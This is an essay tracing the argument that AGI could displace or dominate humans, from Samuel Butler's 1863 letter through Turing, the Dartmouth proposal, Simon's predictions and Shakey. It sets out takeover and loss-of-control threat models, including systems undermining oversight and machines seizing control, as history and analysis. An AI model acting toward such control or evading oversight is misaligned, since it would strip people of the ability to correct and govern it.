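# Artificial general intelligence and the fear of machine dominance: the argument and its public history

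## The claim that machines will outgrow humans, and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do most or all of the cognitive work a human can. One argument about AGI is, in outline, that machines began by imitating single human abilities, will come to match all of them, and will then displace or rule the people who built them. Writers have put forward versions of this argument since 1863, before the computer existed. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an introduction to the field of AI ethics, the philosopher Vincent Müller wrote that AI raises the concerns that any new technology raises, plus "the more fundamental fear" that it may end the era of human control on Earth.

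The usual opposite of AGI is narrow AI, which is competent at only one task or a small set of tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) arranges narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence as three levels of capability. This common picture is slightly misleading because breadth and strength are separate things. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as the journalist George Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), while the first large language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say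 "AGI" mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the machine is conscious.

Most of the argument doesn't depend on whether machines are conscious. To simulate an ability is to reproduce its outward performance, whether or not the machine has the understanding a person would have. A chatbot can write a good letter of condolence, but it isn't obvious that any number of good letters would settle whether it grasps what a death means to the family. Some philosophers think that understanding is just the right kind of performance, while others think the performance could be perfect and the understanding absent. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone who writes letters for a living, since the customer is paying for the letter. Müller makes a similar point about the ethics of using AI, arguing that the issues would remain even if AI were merely "the current face of automation".

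### Where the name came from

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. This hoped-for technology would build things molecule by molecule, using machines that copy themselves. Gubrud feared an arms race in which two rivals with self-copying factories could fill the oceans and near space with weapons in perhaps a day, and whichever struck first would have the advantage. Advanced AI was part of his argument because it could run both the factories and the war without people.

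Gubrud defined AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to copy the brain's design or be "conscious", as long as they could replace human brains in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

The phrase reached AI researchers by another route. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but preferred it to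 the alternatives. It became the title of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel dates to 2005, and then of a conference series. Someone showed him Gubrud's paper only some years later.

The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel objected that this term implies everything else is "weak AI", which needlessly insults the makers of Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used it for a different idea, which he attributes to John Searle and paraphrases roughly as saying that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it has one. "AGI" is neutral on that idea. Goertzel was not fully satisfied with his own term either, since no real system will ever be totally general.

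### Three definitions and one machine

The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on without an agreed meaning. Some critics, including Alex Hanna and Emily Bender in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), think it has no precise meaning. People who use the term tend to define it by a machine's ability to do work, to cover the full range of human thought, or to cope with the unfamiliar.

The 2018 Charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would mean checking whether machines now do most paid jobs better than people, with nobody directing each step. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the best defence of such a definition: AGI matters to society because of its effect on work, so it makes sense to measure that effect. It also gives the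 standard criticism that economic value is not a cognitive property. For example, whether a machine replaces a bookkeeper depends partly on its abilities and partly on what it costs to run.

The Charter also does not specify which occupations count, how much supervision is too much, or which humans the machine has to outperform. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the companies' definitions would fit a comparison with the best person at each task, an average person, or one picked at random. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft once set a more exact threshold of $100 billion in profit.

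Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asks for much more. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (2026), he said that an AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". He measures this against the best that any human brain has done. The machine would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just prove one, or with a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. It would also need the kind of physical intelligence that athletes have. Kantrowitz suggested that people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed because individual humans have done all these things, and he reserved the word for what no human brain can do, such as thinking in fourteen dimensions.

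Other cognitive definitions are less demanding. Google DeepMind's published definition, quoted in *Pathways to AGI*, requires only that the AI be at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated individual as its standard and excludes physical skills. According to *AGI* (2025), a brief by the evaluation group METR, another group at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", instead of a single threshold.

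In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel defines AGI by contrast with narrow systems, which he writes cannot carry what they have learned into contexts qualitatively unlike those they have seen, or reinterpret their task in light of the wider world. When the task changes a little, a human has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system, whereas an AGI would adapt by itself. This definition doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do, so Goertzel could class the language models of 2023 as narrow although they did more kinds of things than any one person. He preferred to call them "closed-scope". Their scope was a large part of what people had already put on the Internet, and he thought they couldn't get far outside it. Humans can, since many of the tasks found on the Internet are things that nobody knew how to do a century ago.

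OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a useful test case for these definitions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him AGI had arrived, but *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that he didn't name a definition. Astra comes closest to meeting the Charter's definition. Given a goal, it can research a topic, update records, build a website or install software largely unaided. Business Standard, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, reports that it scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. Those figures do not show that it outperforms people at most paid work. If a somewhat better version did, and computer work made up most of the value in the economy, it would meet OpenAI's definition. It would still fail Hassabis's,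 because it would have no body with which to play tennis, and because office work doesn't require the ability to found a school of painting.

The verdict is less certain under Goertzel's contrast. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the organisation ARC Prize, puts a system into small, unfamiliar game worlds without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which wipe that reasoning after each move. ARC Prize does not take the higher score as proof of AGI, even if it might be a sign of real adaptability, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules in a way the world does not. Goertzel, who has been using Astra in his own work, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

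### The argument in five steps

The case for fearing machine dominance does not hang on any one of these definitions. Its defenders rarely lay out all of its premises at once, but a full version looks like this:

1. A machine can reproduce any feature of intelligence.
2. Successes at single tasks add up to generality.
3. Machines that reach the human level go on to far exceed it.
4. Greater ability brings power, or else it makes people unnecessary.
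5. Neither the machines' aims nor their owners' incentives protect human standing.

Step 1 concerns only what is possible, not what anyone will build. It usually rests on the view that people are machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called human beings "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines" in a 1956 report, which Hanna and Bender quote. If people are machines that think, there seems to be no reason in principle why other machines could not think too. The later steps depend only on how well machines perform, so someone who doubts that a machine could ever understand anything may still accept the part of step 1 that those steps need.

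Step 2 turns the possibility into an expectation. In the simplest version, machines master chess, then translation, then programming, and so on until no task is left. Agüera y Arcas offers a different route, in which mastering one task brings the others with it. Predicting the next word of a text takes grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so he thinks a system that masters language has the makings of a general one. Goertzel rejects the simplest version. His "core AGI hypothesis" is that building a broad intelligence which generalises strongly is qualitatively different from building a narrow one. He still expects AGI, so one can accept the conclusion of step 2 without believing that chess programs were progress towards AGI.

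There is a modest reason for step 3 and a dramatic one. The modest reason is that there is no particular reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel described to Musser as "an arbitrary point". Computers do not get tired, their owners can copy them without educating each copy for twenty years, and their components pass signals about a million times faster than neurons do. Gubrud concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability." Goertzel adds that a machine able to match people in every respect would very likely be far ahead of them in several, in which case there may never be a machine that is just human-level.

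The dramatic reason to expect machines to outgrow humans is that machines good enough at engineering could design better machines, which would design better ones still, each generation speeding up the next. This feedback process is called an intelligence explosion, and the singularity is the point at which it is said to carry events beyond human prediction or control. Gubrud took the idea of the singularity from a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge.

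The "or" in step 4 separates two quite different outcomes. In the first, machines gain power because they are better at the things that win it, such as planning, persuading and fighting. In the second, people lose power because no one needs them any more, even though nobody seizes it. Gubrud described the second possibility in the military case. Governments have always had to rely on people to make and use weapons, and people slack off, go home to rest and "resist being herded into senseless wars". That reluctance has held governments back, but a fully automated war machine, he wrote, would go into action "without delay or resistance".

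Someone could accept all of this and still be optimistic, expecting the machines to be kind or their owners to make sure that nobody suffers. Step 5 is the claim that we can't count on either. The first hope depends on alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its designers or users intend. The second depends on owners taking care even under competition. OpenAI's Charter expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and Gubrud thought that states would be under the same pressure, each unable to risk falling behind. If either hope fails, people are in trouble, since even perfectly obedient machines can be ordered to attack them.

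### Losing work, losing control, dying out

The argument can end in displacement, machine dominance or extinction, and people who make or mock it often switch between these outcomes. Displacement means that humans lose their economic or social role because machines do the work better or more cheaply. Machine dominance means that machines rather than humans decide what happens, whether they take control by force or people gradually give it to them. METR's brief discusses jobs separately but includes extinction in its discussion of loss of control. METR calls the effect on jobs contested and says it depends on how quickly firms adopt the technology and what regulators allow. It uses "loss of control" to cover a range from people passively giving up oversight to systems actively undermining it.

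Any of these could happen without the others. Machines might do nearly all the work in a country whose citizens still vote on what the machines may do. People might keep their jobs while systems that nobody checks any longer set prices and plan battles. Humanity could also go extinct without any machine disobeying. In the war that Gubrud feared, the weapons on both sides obey their governments, and the fighting kills everyone.

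The endings also depend on different steps. Displacement does not require step 3, because a machine no better than a human worker can still replace one if it is cheaper, and it does not require hostile or mistaken aims. Dominance by force requires nearly everything on the list, including machines whose aims conflict with ours, while gradual dominance requires only that people keep finding it convenient to delegate.

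Gubrud thought that automation would leave city populations without work, and that undemocratic rulers might come to regard them as "surplus". The grimmer possibilities he listed included mass deportation and genocide, ordered by humans rather than machines.

The term existential risk covers human extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lasting rule by machines could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. Temporary mass unemployment would not count, even if it caused great suffering.

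## Machines imagined as humanity's successors, 1863 to 1951

The earliest version of the argument was about steam engines and clocks. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter headed *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer, wrote it after recently reading Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin had explained that offspring vary and those better suited to their surroundings leave more descendants, so new forms appear over many generations. Butler proposed viewing machines in the same way.

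### Butler's argument

Butler wrote that machines were a new kingdom of life, as animals and plants had once been, and that they all descended from the lever. The watch had developed from the "cumbrous clocks of the thirteenth century", and if everyone took to watches, clocks would go extinct as the great reptiles had. Some machines had useless parts that showed what they had descended from. But machines had advanced much faster than plants and animals, making "gigantic strides" from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day.

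Samuel Butler concluded in 1863 that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argued that people kept giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would one day be to them what intellect is to humans. People also fed the machines, repaired them and helped them to reproduce, and more and more people spent their whole lives on this work. Butler predicted that man would eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

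Butler expected people to live fairly comfortably in servitude to machines. The machines would need people to look after them, so they would treat people as a good farmer treats livestock, and they would have no reason to eat them. This would last only until machines could reproduce without human help. He thought that day very remote, and joked about "a fertile union between two steam engines", though he noted that machines already helped to make other machines. He nevertheless called for "war to the death" against every machine, and argued that anyone who objected that this was impossible would be proving that the servitude had already begun.

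The analogy is weakest in what it says does the selecting. In Darwin's theory, nobody chooses which animals survive. Butler saw the difference and wrote that usefulness to man had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among living things. This makes machines more like sheepdogs than wolves. Breeders get obedient dogs by keeping only the obedient ones, and generations of selection for usefulness should likewise make machines more useful, but it is hard to see why it should make them masters.

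Butler gave a partial answer in "The Book of the Machines", three chapters of his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a history of the idea of evolving machines, explain that humans and machines in the novel evolve together, driven by the market. The machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". They need not scheme to do this. Each mill owner buys the best engine for his own mill, and nobody chooses the overall result, which may be a country that would starve if its engines stopped. Because people select machines one purchase at a time, they can select something that is bad for all of them. That seems right, but it shows only that the outcome may be unwanted, not that machines would govern.

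The novel also answers the objection that machines can't reproduce. Bees help flowers breed, and only some ants in a colony breed. So it should not matter that no single engine gives birth to another, since machines as a group already made most machines.

Butler's move from dependence to rule is more doubtful. He acknowledged in the letter that each "race" relied on the other, and dependence alone doesn't settle who is in charge. Farmers depend on their sheep, but the farmer is the master because he decides which animals breed and which go to market, whereas a steam engine decided nothing. Butler's closing challenge, whether people could still get rid of the machines if they wanted to, is a better test, but people can be unable to give something up without being controlled by it, as with a city and its water supply. For machines to decide what happens, their "self-acting power" would have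 to turn into something like judgement, and Butler didn't explain how it would.

Butler's machines also take over in a way that now looks unfamiliar. No single machine has general intelligence, and the machines don't put anyone out of work. The British had long been arguing about machines that replaced workers, a debate that Monti, in *Automated Futures in Early English Science Fiction*, calls by its Victorian name, the Machinery Question. Butler's letter to The Press made nearly the opposite complaint, that machines created too much work and men were "daily bound down as slaves to tend them".

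### How seriously Butler meant it

In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler called the takeover of the machines an "obviously absurd theory" that he had first worked out "for mere fun". In *Erewhon* he had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was "Butler's analogy", which the letter's editors identify as Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736). That book argued from likenesses between nature and scripture to a common divine author. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Butler again denied mocking Darwin and called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy".

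There is some reason to discount these denials. Reviewers had accused Butler of ridiculing a man he revered, so he had a motive to insist that the chapters were harmless. He had also kept returning to the idea, rewriting the 1863 letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel. But he clearly did take seriously a different view, set out in another article for The Press, that machines are extensions of the human body. In 1901 he wrote that this view had led him to a theory of life which he still believed "to be quite sound". It implies that machines are not a rival species, since a steam engine only adds to the strength of the person using it.

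The people in the novel adopt the proposed remedy. The Creativity Post's *Intelligent Machinery Revisited* points out that the machines of Erewhon never take control, because the Erewhonians destroy all modern machinery first.

Later readers have often taken Butler's satire seriously. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote in 1960 of "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler", in a passage that Monti quotes. A recent Slashdot headline, *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, presents the satire as a forecast. But Butler had identified a real fault in the argument. Machines may vary and improve as species do, but it does not follow that they also have interests of their own.

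### Nursemaids, rebels and heirs

Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, had a better answer to the question of how selection could act on machines. In *Ye Machine*, a paper for a Cambridge debating club in about 1867, he described what we would now call a robot, with a brain made of wheels joined by bands. Whenever two wheels turned at the same moment, the band between them tightened, so the machine learned to associate one thing with another. It could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall supposed that it might build others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best at finding fuel would run the longest, so natural selection would operate on machines without any human choosing. Hardly anyone knew of the paper, which was first printed in 1994, according to Taylor and Dorin.

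Most writers were more interested in what would happen to the humans. George Eliot, in an essay of 1879, imagined mass unemployment and the decay of the human mind and body. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground in private rooms, exchanging ideas and growing feeble while one worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. Disaster comes when the Machine's repair apparatus breaks down. The Machine doesn't have to rebel or want anything for the people to die of their dependence on it.

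Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, published in 1920, portrayed a rebellion by artificial workers and gave English the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are made of living material and look human, but their makers have left out feelings and the ability to reproduce because workers do not need them. A factory mass-produces the robots, which are cheaper and more productive than people, and uses them for nearly all of its own work. After one of its scientists experiments with giving them pain and irritability, they come to despise their masters and rise against them. The humans besieged in the factory can bargain only with the written formula for the living material, without which the robots will die out.

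Čapek combined displacement and violent takeover in a plot that films later repeated many times. He also gave the fear a social meaning that it lacks in Butler, because his machines are a workforce that revolts together. But the play is poor evidence that greater ability brings power. The robots were already better workers than people, and they became dangerous only when someone gave them feelings, a change their makers could have avoided. In most of the works that Taylor and Dorin discuss, the rise of the machines is inevitable. They found that only Čapek seriously considered whether humans might control how the machines reproduce.

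Stories in American magazines added the idea of machines that design their own successors. In S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), machines plan their own offspring and no longer need people to service them. John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) is friendlier. Humans and machines live together in peace until aliens invade, and the machines design a superior machine, which designs a better one, until the last of the line drives the invaders off. By then no humans are left, though the last two had consoled themselves that evolution would go on without them, in "a better flesh". The crystallographer J. D. Bernal had suggested in 1929 that people might avoid being replaced by machines if they became machines themselves, one body part at a time. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, so they may well have missed other early versions.

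### "Electronic brains"

Until the 1940s nobody could point to a machine that seemed to think. On 14 February 1946 the University of Pennsylvania presented ENIAC, an electronic computer with 18,000 vacuum tubes, built for the US Army to calculate the paths of shells. It was not the only large computer running at the time, but Martin argues in *ENIAC* that its dramatic unveiling gave it a unique place in public consciousness. Marsden, in *The ENIAC machine*, quotes the New York Times's restrained front-page headline, "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering". Other reports called ENIAC an "electronic brain", a "wizard" and a "man-made robot brain".

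IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* traces such language partly to the way ENIAC's engineers presented the machine. An intelligent machine that ran by itself displayed American power better than one that needed a staff. The six women who operated ENIAC stayed out of sight at the unveiling, and few of the stories mentioned the work needed to make it calculate.

In Britain the phrase "electronic brain" came from Lord Mountbatten. On 31 October 1946 he announced a "revolution of the mind" to the country's radio engineers and predicted chess-playing machines and a reference library the size of a desk. The Christchurch newspaper that had printed Butler's letter soon ran the story as *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946). Within days, Douglas Hartree, a physicist who had used ENIAC, and Charles Darwin, director of the National Physical Laboratory, wrote to The Times to object to the term. Darwin, whose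 laboratory was planning its own computer, was a grandson of the naturalist Butler had written to. He allowed that machines might imitate the unconscious, automatic part of the brain but not the part that thinks.

Some enthusiasts meant the label literally. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), quoted in Infostory's *This Day In Information* (2010), compared computers to a brain built from "hardware and wire instead of flesh and nerves". In extracts in Florida State University's *Giant Brains*, Berkeley tells ENIAC's life story as that of a son, fathered by the Army's Ordnance Department, who began in 1946 "to earn his own living by electronic thinking". Newspapers were more cautious. Ian's *eniac super brain* (2009) lists the headlines "Era of 'Thinking Machines' Forecast in UCLA Preview" and "Mechanical 'Brain' Has Its Troubles", which both put the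 doubtful words in quotation marks.

Calling a computer a "brain" suggested that it had all-round ability. Someone who can do long division can usually also recognise a face and follow a story, so a reader who learned that ENIAC did 5,000 additions a second might expect those other abilities to follow. Engineers called their computers "general-purpose", but they meant something much narrower. As Hartree explained on the radio, such a machine could do many kinds of calculation if someone gave it the right instructions for each.

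The label "electronic brain" also made the computer sound like a rival for people's jobs. In one cartoon of the period, a boss tells an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. Penn State describes research by a scholar named Yood, who suggests that the metaphor helped people understand computers but also made them anxious. The business-machine industry had to run a publicity campaign and testify before Congress to persuade the public that electronic brains would not destroy jobs.

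In May and June 1951 the BBC broadcast talks by five British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, its highbrow station. The station's typical audience was around 90,000, according to *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004). Three of the speakers discussed a remark by Ada Lovelace, the Victorian mathematician, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. Hartree agreed, telling listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, a mathematician at Manchester, had reservations, because even the author of a fairly short program may be unable to predict what it will do. Alan Turing, Newman's colleague, rejected the usual reading of the remark. A machine does what we order, he said, but we need not know the consequences of our orders. He thought it "not altogether unreasonable" to call computers brains,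 although he meant what they might become, not the ones then in use.

Turing and Hartree had disagreed since 1946. Gonçalves's *Lady Lovelace's Objection* shows that, as well as technical questions, their disagreement touched on whether talk of thinking machines belonged to a fashion for decrying human reason that "leads straight to Nazism".

### Turing's heretical theory

Turing went further in another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). He gave it on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk each week. He argued against the saying "You cannot make a machine to think for you".

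Turing's answer started with learning. One could start with a fairly simple machine and put it through a suitable range of experience, much of it chosen by a teacher, so nobody would have to write down everything an intelligent machine knew. The machine would build up "indexes of experiences", lists of the situations it had been in, what it had done and how well that had turned out. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) had compared this kind of education to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. As in Butler, people do the selecting, but they now select for intelligence itself. Turing expected this to go faster than natural selection because the experimenter can think about what to try next.

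Turing asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that thinking machines were possible. He expected intellectuals to oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but thought this fear was probably mistaken, since there would be plenty of work in trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers".

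Turing gave two differences between machines and people as reasons to think this likely. The first is that machines would not die. He had estimated in 1948 that a human education takes twenty years or more, and most of what a person learns is lost at death, while a machine could go on learning. The second is that machines could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits", so each would benefit from what the others had found out. Turing did not say here that machines would design better machines, a step I. J. Good added in 1965 with his "intelligence explosion".

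He concluded that people should "therefore" expect machines "to take control" sooner or later, and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing's "therefore" leaves out a step, because he had given reasons to expect superior intelligence but had not said why the machines would want control or how they would get it. One possible explanation is that if people can no longer follow the machines' reasoning but do better when they take the machines' advice, they may end up taking it about everything. That would be a gradual handover much like Butler's, except that Turing's machines would have the judgement Butler's engines lacked. But Turing did not make this argument, and in his Third Programme talk he had allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".

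### Whether Turing was joking

Scholars disagree about how to take these remarks. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 that the vision of machines taking control was "no doubt" comic-strip stuff. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued in 2015 that Turing was gently mocking people who panicked about machines, though she found "a serious edge" to the humour. Another interpretation is that Turing was satirising intellectuals in comfortable positions and rather hoped that machines would humble them.

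There is good evidence that Turing was at least partly teasing. Denis Williams, a friend from Cambridge, remembered that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". In June 1949 Turing told The Times that a sonnet written by a machine "will be better appreciated by another machine". A Benedictine monk, Illtyd Trethowan, then wrote to the paper that even materialists might have to guard themselves, "like Butler's Erewhonians", against hostile machines. Turing had loved *Erewhon* since his youth and didn't need Trethowan to remind him of it, but when he mentioned the book on the radio he may have been joking at the expense of such critics. The best evidence for the satirical reading is a 1947 lecture in which he predicted that the "masters" who planned the computer's work would defend their jobs with "well chosen gibberish" once machines could do them.

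None of this shows that Turing disbelieved what he was saying. He made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, to mathematicians, in a philosophy journal and on the radio. His friend Robin Gandy recalled that Turing meant the 1950 paper as "propaganda", to persuade philosophers and scientists to take the intelligence of computers seriously. In the Third Programme talk he refused to offer the usual "grain of comfort", that some human quality would always be beyond a machine. He also spoke there of humiliation for the whole species, which doesn't fit well with a joke aimed only at professors.

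Turing probably found the intellectuals' horror funny but still thought they had reason to be horrified. It is harder to tell how firmly he expected a takeover. In the heretical talk he predicted one only on an assumption made for the sake of argument. In the other talk he said that if the danger came at all, it would "almost certainly be within the next millennium", which was soon enough to "give us anxiety". When Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge closed the BBC series three weeks later, he told listeners that they could count the world's working electronic digital computers on the fingers of one hand, and that none had yet been programmed to play bridge.

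## From simulating single tasks to predicting general intelligence, 1955 to 1985

Turing had asked his listeners to assume that a machine could think, and in August 1955 four American researchers proposed to start showing that one could. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They would work from the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. The project gave the field its name, and the conjecture is still the best-known statement of step 1.

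The conjecture is stronger than step 1 requires, because it holds both that a machine can reproduce any feature of intelligence and that somebody can first describe that feature precisely. Yet a machine may do something that nobody knows how to describe. Nobody has written down how people recognise a friend's face, but programs have learned to recognise faces from examples. McCarthy and colleagues listed "neuron nets", networks of simple artificial brain cells, among their topics, but for most of the next thirty years the money and prestige went to researchers who wrote their descriptions as rules.

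The conjecture also treats each feature of intelligence separately. Someone who had described memory, planning and language might still not know how to make them work together, and this gap causes much of the trouble with step 2. The four proposers wrote that existing computers might be too slow and too small, but that the "major obstacle" was that nobody could yet write programs that took full advantage of them.

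### Simon's ten years

When Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came to the Dartmouth meeting, they already had a program, the Logic Theorist, which they had written with Cliff Shaw. It searched for proofs in elementary logic and eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Trying every possible chain of steps would have taken far too long, so the program used heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing what to try. Heuristics save time but can miss the answer.

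Simon thought heuristics would let computers solve nearly every other kind of problem, and said so in a 1957 speech written with Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length. A well-structured problem, such as scheduling a factory, can be stated in numbers and solved by a known method. Most executive decisions are ill-structured. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy "is searching for words, not numbers", and nobody can say exactly how to score a school system. Simon told his audience that computers had begun to solve problems of this kind too, and that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create".

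Simon cited several examples as evidence. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and another played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music in the manner of Palestrina. Simon warned that such examples were "still very few", but he concluded that "in a visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. However, the program that designed motors couldn't play checkers, and adding more such programs to the list would not have made any of them broader.

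Simon also made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a computer would be the world chess champion. This took until 1997, when Deep Blue, a vastly more powerful computer than those of Simon's time, beat Garry Kasparov. Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program by William McCune settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra that had been open for some sixty years, though whether this counts as important is a matter of judgment.

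The prediction about music has no clear date, because it depended on the opinion of critics, and Simon already had one "competent judge" who found ILLIAC's work interesting. Finally, he expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give a fuller wording, which adds "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" as an alternative form. Psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily. Computer models became important in psychology, but most of its theories had not taken either form by 1967, and they still have not.

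Simon's chess prediction is the most instructive of the four because it came true, though thirty years late, and the winning machine could do nothing except play chess.

Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributes the prediction to a 1960 book, while Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, dates it to 1965, so the deadline was either 1980 or 1985. Claude Shannon, one of the Dartmouth proposers, said in 1961 that he expected something close to the robots of science fiction in ten or fifteen years. Marvin Minsky, another of the proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

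None of this had happened by 1985. The programs that most excited industry at the time were expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists in a single field. Mitchell calls them brittle. They often failed when a case differed from what the rule-writers had in mind, because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never thought to write down.

### The first electronic person

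Magazines presented these forecasts in a more frightening form. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told the readers of Fortune that the computer gave man's ancient fears "a reality and immediacy no other invention ever has". The press later covered a robot called Shakey, a box of electronics on wheels at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California. According to SRI's *Shakey the Robot*, the New York Times wrote about it in 1968 and National Geographic printed its picture in 1970. The article that people remember is *Shaky, the first electronic person*, which the journalist Brad Darrach (1970) wrote for Life.

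Darrach watched a scientist type an instruction to push a block off a platform. Shakey looked into one room after another until it found the platform, then pushed a ramp against it and rolled up. Darrach got gooseflesh, and wrote that Shakey's "brain" demonstrated that machines can think. He also reported Minsky's prediction that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky said it would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months later. People might not be able to control it. "If we're lucky," he said, "they might decide to keep us as pets." Butler had joked that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. Now a leading scientist in the field seemed to be telling millions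 of readers the same thing.

Other researchers thought Minsky's dates were too optimistic, and many of them told Darrach they would need fifteen years. Neither eight years nor fifteen was enough. Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him, so it is fairer to judge him by the "generation" he predicted in his own book.

Shakey's feat was ingenious but much narrower than it looked. Its computer stored facts about the rooms as statements in formal logic, for example that a certain door was open or a certain box was in room two. It also stored a list of actions, with the conditions each required and the changes each would make. A planning program called STRIPS searched for actions that would lead from the current situation to the goal. Shakey had to be on the platform to push the block, and it needed a ramp against the edge to get onto the platform, so it first had to go and push the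 ramp there. The plan worked because people had already decided which facts about the rooms mattered and what each action would change.

They had also built the rooms to suit the robot. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017) describes half a dozen rooms containing large geometric blocks, with paint that made the edges visible to a poor television camera and dark baseboards to steer by. Even there, according to Nilsson (2010), who worked on the project, Shakey could mistake shadows and reflections for obstacles, and it could not start a second problem until it had finished the first. Usually nothing in its surroundings changed unless the robot changed it. Darrach thought that a suitably equipped Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Edward Feigenbaum estimates that the real one probably never travelled a kilometre in total. The Pentagon's research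 agency stopped funding it in 1972.

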